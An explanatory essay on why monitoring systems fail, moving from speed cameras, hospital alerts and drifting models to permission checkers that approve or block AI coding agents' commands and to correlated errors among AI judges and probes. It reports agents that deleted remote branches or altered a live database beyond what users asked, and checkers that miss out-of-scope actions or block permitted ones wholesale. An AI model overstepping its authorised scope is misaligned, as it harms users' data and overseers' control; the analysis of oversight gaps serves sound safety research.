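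The roads minister, Justin Madders, said that ministers would not accept even a hypothetical risk of wrongful prosecution. That is defensible for a criminal offence, but if the known fault were the only one, turning off the cameras would lose more than 2,000 correct activations for every wrong one it prevented. National Highways offered extra patrols in the meantime, and the police still had mobile cameras and average-speed cameras. The government kept the pause quiet for two months, partly because it feared that drivers would behave differently if they knew. This fear was reasonable, because Toronto's drivers did speed up when they knew their cameras had gone. But because of the secrecy, wrongly fined drivers did not learn that they had grounds to object.

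### An error rate depends on who looks

National Highways arrived at the figure of 2,650 by reviewing its own data after a driver showed it what to check. A city that never does such a review can honestly report a much lower number.

Baltimore used to say that its speed cameras had an error rate of a quarter of one percent. URS, a consulting firm, audited the system as it ran in 2012 and found that more than 10 percent of tickets were wrong. The city kept the audit secret, and the public learned of it when the Baltimore Sun obtained the results in 2014. Baltimore had been issuing roughly 700,000 tickets a year, so the city's rate implied about 1,750 wrong tickets a year, while the audit's implied about 70,000.

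Both rates could describe the same tickets. If 10 percent are wrong, but only one in 40 drivers who get a wrong ticket gets it cancelled, the city will record errors in 0.25 percent of tickets. As in New York, some people would rather pay a $40 ticket than dispute it, and a driver who was going at about the limit may not be sure that the camera was wrong.

The Sun's reporters had already found wrong tickets without the audit, including one for a car stopped at a red light. Each ticket came with timestamped photographs, so anyone could calculate the car's speed from the distance it moved between two photographs and compare it with the camera's reading. English motorway drivers had no similar way to check the speed limit unless they had a dashcam.

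Maryland's local governments now report their erroneous camera citations to the state. For 2025, Baltimore City reported no erroneous citations out of 577,069, while Charles County reported 1,095 out of 30,136, or 3.6 percent. At Charles County's rate, Baltimore would have had about 21,000.

Baltimore's report of zero errors is hard to believe, even if its cameras are much better than they were in 2012. If each citation had only a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of no errors in 577,069 would be about 0.3 percent. The city and the county probably count different things. For example, one might record an error whenever a reviewer finds a misread plate, and the other only when a court throws out a citation. Someone who used the returns to choose the most reliable programme would choose Baltimore's, although Charles County may have reported more errors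 because it looked harder for them.

A few bad devices can also produce most of the errors. Ireland's state auditor reported in September 2026 that faults in two fixed cameras had invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences (Cunningham, 2026, *C&AG*). That is slightly more than the number of wrong activations from all 154 English cameras. An auditor who checked a sample of cameras could easily miss two bad ones, so checking a few tickets from every camera is better than checking many tickets from a few cameras.

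### Alerts that stopped

Every wrong ticket reaches someone who may know that it is wrong. When a hospital alert stops appearing, nobody receives anything.

Amiodarone, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, can damage the thyroid gland. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, the record software reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients who had been taking it. Then the drug's internal code changed in another computer system. The reminder's rule still checked for the old code, so it missed patients whose records had the new one. Because the reminder still appeared for patients with the old code, it became gradually less frequent instead of stopping all at once. The hospital discovered the fault years later, when the reminder failed to appear during a demonstration.

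Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) describe this case and three others from the same hospital in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*. A reminder to screen children for lead poisoning stopped working after someone accidentally edited its rule. The other two faults produced unwanted alerts. A software upgrade caused many spurious alerts, and a fault in an outside drug classification system led the software to recommend drugs such as aspirin to patients already taking one.

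Doctors can tell immediately that something is wrong when they see a recommendation for aspirin next to a drug list that includes aspirin, but they can't tell a reminder that failed to appear from one that wasn't needed. Suppose a hospital has 500 doctors who each normally see a certain reminder four times a year. If the reminder stops, a doctor could go three months without seeing it and not suspect a problem. But the hospital's total would drop from about 167 reminders a month to none, which anyone who checked would notice.

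An alert that fails silently can also do more harm than having no alert, as with the medical students whose simulated prescribing system failed to warn them. Doctors who rely on a reminder may have stopped keeping track of which patients are due for a test.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee their hospitals' clinical software. Of those who responded, 93 percent had experienced at least one malfunction of this kind, and two-thirds had at least one a year. The survey was preliminary. Officers who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to reply, but they could report only the malfunctions that somebody had found.

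### How to notice that an alert has gone quiet

The Oregon study by Kassakian and colleagues shows how a hospital can search for faulty alert rules. The researchers used five years of records to count how often each of 226 alerts had appeared each month, then had experts examine graphs of the counts for sudden changes. The experts found 21 suspicious changes. Four were real malfunctions, eight were harmless, and the researchers couldn't settle the other nine.

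All four malfunctions came from how people maintained the rules. In one, staff had accidentally added a drug code to a list and then removed it. In another, nobody had switched on a seasonal alert. A change to the underlying data caused the third, and the fourth followed an edit to the drugs in the alert's rule. The software ran as programmed in every case, so testing the software alone would have found nothing wrong.

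Examining graphs takes a lot of time, so Kassakian and colleagues also tried statistical process control, a method from factories. A computer calculates how many times an alert usually appears each month and how much that count varies, then flags any month outside the normal range. If an alert appears about 100 times a month with a standard deviation of 10, a typical rule would flag any month below 70 or above 130. The method suited 154 of the 226 alerts. It caught 95 percent of the anomalies, but only 29 percent of its flags were correct, so the staff who checked the alerts would also have faced many false alarms.

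The method works badly for rare alerts. If an alert appears four times a month on average, the monthly count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about two, so three standard deviations below the average is less than zero. The alert could stop completely without being flagged. A rule that counts consecutive silent months would work better. With an average of four alerts a month, the chance of a silent month is about 2 percent, and the chance of two in a row is about 1 in 3,000.

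Even this is too slow for an alert that should appear only once in several years, which may be the alert that matters most. A hospital could instead create a fictitious patient whose record should trigger the alert, and check every week that it does. Plants use an equivalent test to find hidden faults in interlocks. The hospital's test has a similar weakness, since the alert would have kept passing if the fictitious patient's record had used the old amiodarone code.

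### Models that drift

The amiodarone reminder failed because of one identifiable change. A predictive model can deteriorate without anyone making a mistake, because it is trained on past patients and is then used on new ones. The hospital may start to admit older people, or doctors may start to routinely order a blood test that they used to order only when they were worried, so that having had the test is no longer a sign of danger.

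In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues measured how models that predict sudden kidney damage in hospital patients slowly deteriorate. They built seven models from patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on patients from the next nine years. The models remained about as good at ranking patients by risk, but they came to overestimate that risk, largely because kidney damage had become less common. The overestimates grew in the older statistical models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network.

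A hospital that checked only the ranking, the usual measure of accuracy, would have seen nothing wrong. But suppose it alerts staff to any patient with a predicted risk above 20 percent, and the model has come to overestimate risks by half. A patient with a true risk of 14 percent would then get a score of 21 percent and set off an alert. Staff would receive more and more unnecessary alerts.

The pandemic produced a much faster change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that daily alerts from Epic's sepsis model rose by 43 percent even though the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9 to 21 percent. Some of the additional alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had postponed routine operations and the remaining patients were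 sicker. But the University of Michigan's hospital turned the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021).

Michigan noticed the problem because the model began giving more alerts. If the same change had led to fewer alerts, overworked staff might have welcomed the drop, and the hospital would have needed a record of missed sepsis cases to find the problem.

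Such a record takes time to compile, and someone has to decide which patients really had sepsis. More recent work therefore tries to detect changes in a model's input data without waiting for confirmed diagnoses. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of doing this on chest X-rays, including whether they could detect the arrival of COVID-19. It found that a model's measured performance did not reliably show whether its inputs had changed, and that the detection methods depended heavily on the number of images available.

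Monitoring a model's inputs can give early warning of problems, but it can't replace checking whether its predictions are correct. A new X-ray machine might make every image slightly brighter and set off the detector even though the model's predictions are still accurate. Or a new treatment might make a once-dangerous condition harmless while the patients and their measurements stay the same. The inputs would then look normal, but the predictions would be wrong.

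A successful model can also spoil the data needed to check it. Suppose it correctly flags 100 patients who would all develop sepsis without treatment, and early treatment prevents 60 of the cases. Those 60 patients will look like false alarms in the records. If the hospital retrains the model on those records, it will underestimate such patients' risk and may stop flagging them.

### How people's standards drift

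People who enforce rules also change, though usually gradually. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food-safety inspections. Inspectors reported fewer violations the longer they had spent inspecting that day, and fewer when an inspection threatened to keep them past their usual finishing time. After visiting a place with poor hygiene, they reported more violations in their next inspection.

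Unlike this kind of tiredness, which disappears overnight, an auditor's familiarity with a site can build up over years. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply large companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the same factory before. Improvements at the factories are an unlikely explanation, because new auditors should then have reported fewer violations too. Less experienced and less trained teams also reported fewer violations, so a factory's result depended on who audited it.

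These differences are unfair, but they make drift easier to detect. If nine inspectors each report eight violations per visit and a tenth gradually falls from eight to four, a manager can see the drop by comparing their records. A colleague who joins the tenth inspector for a day may also ask why a blocked fire exit isn't in the report. Comparing the English motorway cameras with each other would have revealed much less, because the same upgrade had given them all the same fault.

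Colleagues can't correct a drift in standards that they share. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) calls this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a study of the American space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its seven crew. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to damage them. Engineers first found damage after a flight in 1981. They investigated, concluded that the remaining margin was safe, and flew again. When later flights came back with more damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted.

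On the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against launching in unusually cold weather, and managers overruled them. The engineers challenged the decision, which no camera or alert rule can do, but only after damaged O-rings had come to seem normal over the years. Vaughan argues that the managers were following procedures that had gradually come to allow the damage, and weren't knowingly breaking safety rules.

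This is an extreme case, and people remember it because it ended in disaster. Supervisors at the Buncefield fuel depot had similarly got used to a gauge that stuck about once a week. Comparing the shuttle's rings with the original requirement would have revealed a serious problem in any year, but comparing them with the previous flight might have shown only a small change. Automatic monitoring can make the same mistake. If a hospital's software recalculates the normal range from the last few months, an alert that stops firing as gradually as the amiodarone reminder did may never fall outside that range.

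## Experiments comparing people and AI models as approvers of AI actions

Many programmers have got used to a box for approving or rejecting an AI coding agent's commands, much as the supervisors at Buncefield got used to a gauge that stuck. A coding agent is an AI model that reads files, writes code and runs commands on a person's computer, sometimes for hours, so its mistakes can do damage that a chatbot's wrong answer can't. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, keeps a log of such mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a remote server, and another that tried to alter a live database. Both agents were trying to help but did more than the user wanted.

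Agents therefore ask permission. In manual mode, Claude Code stops to ask the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In auto mode, a second AI model, the permission checker, answers instead. It examines most actions before they happen, but skips edits inside the project and harmless actions such as reading a file. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. It makes a quick first decision that leans towards blocking, and reasons at length only about the actions it would block. If it still blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask the user.

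### Approval fatigue among developers

Approval fatigue is a form of alarm fatigue in which people keep clicking "approve" on permission prompts and stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of prompts. Like a hospital's override rate, that figure doesn't show whether people are paying attention, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful user would approve those too.

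Users' settings are better evidence. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Among users of the command-line version, 43 percent have a standing rule that allows, for example, any Python program. An agent can do almost anything with a Python program, so such a rule removes most of the protection, though it looks much narrower than turning the prompts off.

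Prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that the user's review played a part in 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

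*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The figure was only slightly lower among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, at 61 percent compared with 67 percent for the rest. These are self-reports, and approving a familiar action quickly may be sensible. But code review doesn't catch every harmful action approved hastily, because a command can delete data or read a password without changing the code.

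Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without looking closely, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, an adjustment that matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve actions faster.

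### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic tested people and its permission checker on the same commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

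The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the checker stopped 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how many only the checker stopped and how many only the testers stopped, so readers can calculate how many both stopped and how many neither stopped.

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
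| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the company had used both the person and the checker and let either one block a command, 110 commands would have got through, compared with 116 for the checker alone. The combined miss rate would have been 10.4 percent, compared with 11.0 percent for the checker alone and 86.4 percent for the person alone. To get that small improvement over the checker, the person would have had to answer every prompt.

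Testers and the checker also missed the same commands more often than they would by chance. Testers stopped 15 percent of the commands that the checker blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed. If the two had failed independently, testers would have stopped about 16 of the checker's 116 misses instead of 6. Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts this overlap when some cases are harder than others. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, one hard command could explain most of the overlap.

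People also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. The decline resembles the one in Mackworth's clock test, although these testers were clicking away interruptions rather than watching for a rare signal. People who rush may also get through more prompts and so make up more of the late results, which could explain part of the decline. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when the dangerous commands appeared.

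### What the testers had at stake

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code or data of their own to lose. Some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in it could do harm. A developer who sees an agent about to delete the company's customer records has a much better reason to stop and read. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

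Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show how much people differ in their ability to catch them. Everyone might have about a one in seven chance of noticing such a command, or one tester in seven might read every prompt and catch nearly every dangerous command while the others don't read the prompts at all. In the second case, a company could benefit from finding the careful people and assigning them to review the most dangerous actions.

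Anthropic also doesn't say how often the testers refused harmless commands. A tester or checker that refused every command would have had a perfect score. Users in ordinary sessions refuse about 3 percent of prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, they were between four and five times as likely to refuse the dangerous one, which would mean at least some of them were reading the prompts.

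*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured misses and false alarms among people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and seven went further, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action allowed about 40 percent of the actions that went further (misses) and blocked about 6 percent of the necessary ones (false alarms).

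This is far better than Anthropic's testers did, probably for several reasons. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount or the recipient. There were only 18 prompts, and seven were for actions that should be blocked, so people weren't looking for something rare. They also had no other work to do. The 40 percent miss rate may even be too high, because one of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people approved and many users would welcome. People blocked the other six actions 68 percent of the time.

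Another 44 people in Yan's experiment saw only the actions that an AI model had flagged. The model flagged all seven actions that went too far and three of the 11 necessary ones. But people then approved those seven 46 percent of the time. If the model had been able to block actions itself, it would have stopped all seven, but also three that the user needed.

How often people reject a request also depends on what they are asked to approve. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3 percent of single commands. People probably read the plans, because they are in ordinary language and describe something the user cares about. But many of the rejections may only reflect a preference for a different approach, so the 39 percent figure doesn't measure how well people notice danger.

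People can also think at length and still agree with an agent without judging independently. In a trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), 50 professional analysts worked through a statistical problem with an AI agent. At each of four decisions, a coin toss determined which of two reasonable options the agent favoured. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. Both options were defensible, so these choices weren't mistakes, but the coin toss had determined most of the analysis. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

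### Figures from real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. A model graded each one for how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. In 6.3 percent of the sessions where users approved actions by hand, the agent did serious harm (at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database) that nobody had explicitly asked for. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4 percent.

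These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if both modes produced the same number of harmful sessions. If each mode produced 24 but the software flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 automatic ones, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent. Users also choose their own mode, and people who work on live databases may choose differently from people building a hobby website. The model that graded the sessions could have missed the same harms as the checker. The comparison is still useful because it involves real work, which the experiment lacks, and it found a difference in the same direction.

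In March 2026 Anthropic published figures for an earlier version of the checker. It missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions, and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. The quick first decision alone missed 6.6 percent of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of the ordinary ones. Adding the slower second look therefore removed nearly all the false alarms but more than doubled the misses.

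With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent gives a session with 25 harmless actions about a 10 percent chance of at least one wrong block. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, has a block in about 10 percent of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the checker is useful. False alarms alone could produce that figure. They do less harm here than in a hospital, though, because the agent usually tries another way without anyone having to respond.

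Anthropic sells Claude Code and wanted to make auto mode the standard setting, which it did for most individual and team customers in August 2026. But it has also published results unfavorable to the checker. In its March article, it called switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Simon Willison, a software developer, points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would have got through even in the August experiment.

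### Three checkers and the limits nobody had stated

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) reports much worse results. It tested the permission checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The agents carried out 128 routine jobs, such as cancelling tasks on a shared computer, restarting services and deleting old files. An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change in each job, and any action that affected something else counted as out of scope.

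Claude Code's checker approved 54 percent of the out-of-scope actions that its agent attempted and blocked 37 percent of the permitted ones. The figures were 80 and 31 percent for Qwen Code's checker, and 93 and 10 percent for Codex's. Qwen Code's and Codex's checkers therefore blocked permitted actions slightly more often than out-of-scope ones. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that any of the three checkers could tell out-of-scope actions from permitted ones.

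This is because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions crossed limits that nobody had stated. In one job, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. According to the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the user doesn't mention this. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approves because the files are old and within the range.

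Yang and colleagues then added a statement of the limits to each request and had the checkers judge the same recorded actions again. The table compares these judgements with those from a repeat of the original test.

| Checker | Misses, limits unstated | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, limits unstated | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
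| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Better information reduced both kinds of error. The table also shows that these checkers are less consistent than a speed camera. In three runs on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's checker missed 13, then 10, then 16.

More capable models didn't solve the problem. With a stronger model from the same company, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but the stronger model refused every request for the slower second look, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134. A count of blocked actions can therefore include many that no model judged to be wrong.

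Telling the checkers more about the files and tasks didn't help by itself either. Knowing that a file belongs to Maria gives a checker no reason to protect it unless someone has said that Maria's files are off limits. The extra information did help once the limits were stated. In a separate test with a range of models, stating the limits cut misses from 58 to 9 percent, and also showing the models what the agent had read cut them to 2 percent. Many of the misses that remained after the limits were stated came from commands that cancelled a task by its number, which doesn't reveal whose task it is. Anthropic deliberately hides what the agent has read from its own checker so that nothing in a file or web page can influence the decision, but this also means the checker can miss commands like these.

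Missing information doesn't explain all of the misses. Codex's checker rates how clearly the user has authorised an action and how much harm it could do. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 of the out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, but still approved 16 of them. Its explanation nearly always mentioned that the action was small or reversible.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that models can apply a rule once they have it. It tested eight checkers on 160 cases in which the same action was sometimes allowed and sometimes forbidden, depending on the written evidence of permission. Two checkers got every case right, and the others made mistakes. An action such as a refund doesn't look harmful even when the person requesting it lacks the authority, and one checker designed to detect harmful content approved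 72 of the 80 forbidden actions.

In a separate test, Jing and colleagues added a second reviewer. The first reviewer had approved only one of 448 forbidden requests. The second caught that one but rejected 171 lawful requests that the first had approved.

### Obvious danger and ordinary actions

The planted commands in Anthropic's experiment were dangerous no matter who had asked for them, so a checker could recognise them from the text alone. Deleting an old file, by contrast, is wrong only if the file belongs to someone else. A checker can therefore stop 89 percent of the planted commands but fewer than half of the actions that are wrong only in some contexts.

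A checker's overall miss rate depends on how many of the bad actions are obviously dangerous and how many break an unstated limit. Suppose it misses 11 percent of the first kind and 54 percent of the second. Out of 100 bad actions, it would miss about 15 if 90 were obviously dangerous and the rest broke an unstated limit, but about 50 if only 10 were obviously dangerous. Nobody has published the proportions for ordinary use, and Yang and colleagues' jobs can't be used to estimate them because the benchmark they used left its requests ambiguous on purpose. Unclear permission is still a problem in practice. When Anthropic examined the misses among its 52 real cases, the checker had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), for instance, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the PR's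 history.

Nobody has tested people on the 143 out-of-scope actions. The user has a great advantage in knowing things the request leaves out, such as which files belong to a colleague. But this helps only if the prompt shows whose files they are and the user reads it. A prompt that gives only a task number would leave the user as badly informed as the checker.

Stating the limits before the agent starts may be better. When Yang and colleagues reran the jobs with the limits in the request, the three agents attempted no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. In the original runs, 91 jobs had ended with changes the user hadn't authorised. The agents, like the checkers, hadn't been told the limits in those runs, and once they were, the checkers had nothing to catch.

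Those limits came from the answer key, however, so they were complete and correct. Real users would have to write their own, and Yan's experiment suggests that they may not want to. A third group of 35 people set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which only put off the decision. When the assistant later asked about actions that went beyond the user's request, the participants approved two-thirds of them.

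## Measurements of how far AI models share mistakes

A company could have a second AI model check the same actions that its permission checker reviews, but how much this would help depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Most measurements of shared mistakes come from exam questions and short reading tasks, where researchers know the right answers, rather than from coding agents' commands.

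### Separating shared mistakes from shared success

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are usually right, so researchers have to adjust for accuracy before concluding that the models work in similar ways.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. A question with four options has three wrong answers, so two models guessing at random would match on a third of these questions. This measure doesn't suit permission checkers, because a checker can only approve or block an action, so two checkers that are both wrong always give the same wrong answer. For checkers, the relevant measure is how often both are wrong about the same action.

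Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a similarity score that works like Cohen's kappa:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 70 percent of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 49 percent and both would choose the same wrong answer on 3 percent (0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3), so they would agree on 52 percent. If they actually agree on 76 percent, that is 24 points above 52, out of a possible 48, so their score is 0.5. A score of zero means they are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that are almost evenly split between the same two answers don't count as opposites just because they lean different ways.

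Another method is to give each model a record with a 1 for every mistake and a 0 for every right answer, and then calculate the correlation r between two records. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

Suppose two checkers each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, 1 percent of dangerous actions get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.391, about 4.5 percent do, and the second checker catches only 55 percent of what the first misses, instead of 90 percent.

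### The same wrong answers

Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing. On another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. One model from Google and one from the company Writer matched on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the two models. Such a close match suggests one may be based on the other, so a customer who buys from two companies may not be getting two different models.

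Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more wrong answers. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even if they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their own similarity score when they compared each of 130 models only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions, so the fact that better models have mostly hard questions left to get wrong can't explain much of the trend.

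Some of the overlap may come from the questions. A tempting wrong answer would mislead many people too, but these comparisons included only models. A mistake in the answer key also looks like a shared error, because every model that knows the right answer is marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this with 15 small models estimating quantities. About 5.5 percent of the key's answers looked doubtful, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only about 5 percent.

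### From nine judges to 32

Developers often use AI models as judges to grade text or decisions produced by other models. Kohli showed pairs of sentences to nine judges from seven model families and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The Kish formula therefore gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 9.1 percent of those answers were wrong. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent of their unanimous answers.

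Kohli repeated the test on three other tasks.

| Task | Average correlation | Effective votes | Majority vote correct | Best single judge correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better of two AI answers (RewardBench) | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

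Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. On the first task, a model from Anthropic and one from Google had the highest correlation, 0.60, while two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44. A panel with only the best judge from each family was worth 1.93 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456, perhaps because they followed similar reasoning to the same wrong answer.

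Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 newer models on the first three tasks and found that the panel provided between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. Under the Kish formula, these figures imply an average correlation of 0.43 to 0.49, higher than Kohli found on each task. This fits the trend of better models making more similar mistakes, but the larger panel also had several models from most of the companies, which may have raised the correlation. A different panel of 32 models, which judged whether online comments were toxic, provided 1.68 effective votes.

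These counts depend on what the panel is for. If it is meant to show how divided people are, for example when 60 in 100 choose one answer, 30 another and 10 a third, the panel's split can be compared with theirs. By that measure, the 32 judges on the sentence and explanation tasks were as informative as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. A measure of how much the judges' departures from the human answers varied gave a count of 4.2 to 6.5. For a safety check with a right answer, the count of about two is the most relevant because it is based on mistakes.

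### Overseers that read a model's activations

An overseer can use a probe as well as what a model writes. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text, as input. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested whether probes on two models would share fewer mistakes than the models' yes-or-no answers. It used 15 open models and measured how often both overseers in a pair accepted the same false claim.

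Both models accepted 13.3 percent of false claims when giving their own answers and 9.1 percent with probes. The probes did better almost entirely because they were more accurate, since the average correlation between errors was slightly higher with probes (0.28) than without (0.25). The comparison also favoured the probes, because Gorbett and colleagues had trained them on labelled claims but had not trained the models this way for their own answers.

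Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent of false claims. With another kind of probe, shared mistakes rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. A lower correlation may therefore be little help in choosing a second overseer.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. They asked each overseer separately whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If two overseers accept both claims, they must share a mistake. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the method misses their mistakes. On three of the four datasets in this test, the method detected only 5 to 39 percent of the probes' shared mistakes.

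### Comparisons with people and with safety checks

Kohli estimates that a human panel would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. Kohli simulated the human panel by drawing ten labels for each item from the pooled answers of the 100 people. The draws for each item are independent, so the simulated people tend to fail together only because some items are harder than others. The estimate may be fair for ten strangers picked at random, but it is weak evidence about ten inspectors who trained together, follow the same manual and discuss their cases.

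The answer key also favours people, because the correct answer is whatever most of the 100 people chose. A mistake that most people make therefore counts as correct. If all nine models avoid that mistake, all nine answers count as wrong, which makes the models look more alike.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands allows a more direct comparison between people and a model. The published counts give a correlation of about 0.09 between the testers' misses and the checker's, much lower than 0.391. But the testers missed so many commands that the correlation couldn't have exceeded 0.14, even if they had approved everything the checker allowed. The low figure is therefore poor evidence that people and models have different blind spots.

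Sentence tasks may also exaggerate how often models fail together, because many of their answers are disputable. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. But disputable answers aren't the whole explanation. The nine judges together were still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, and RewardBench, which has fixed right answers, gave the second-lowest count in Kohli's tests.

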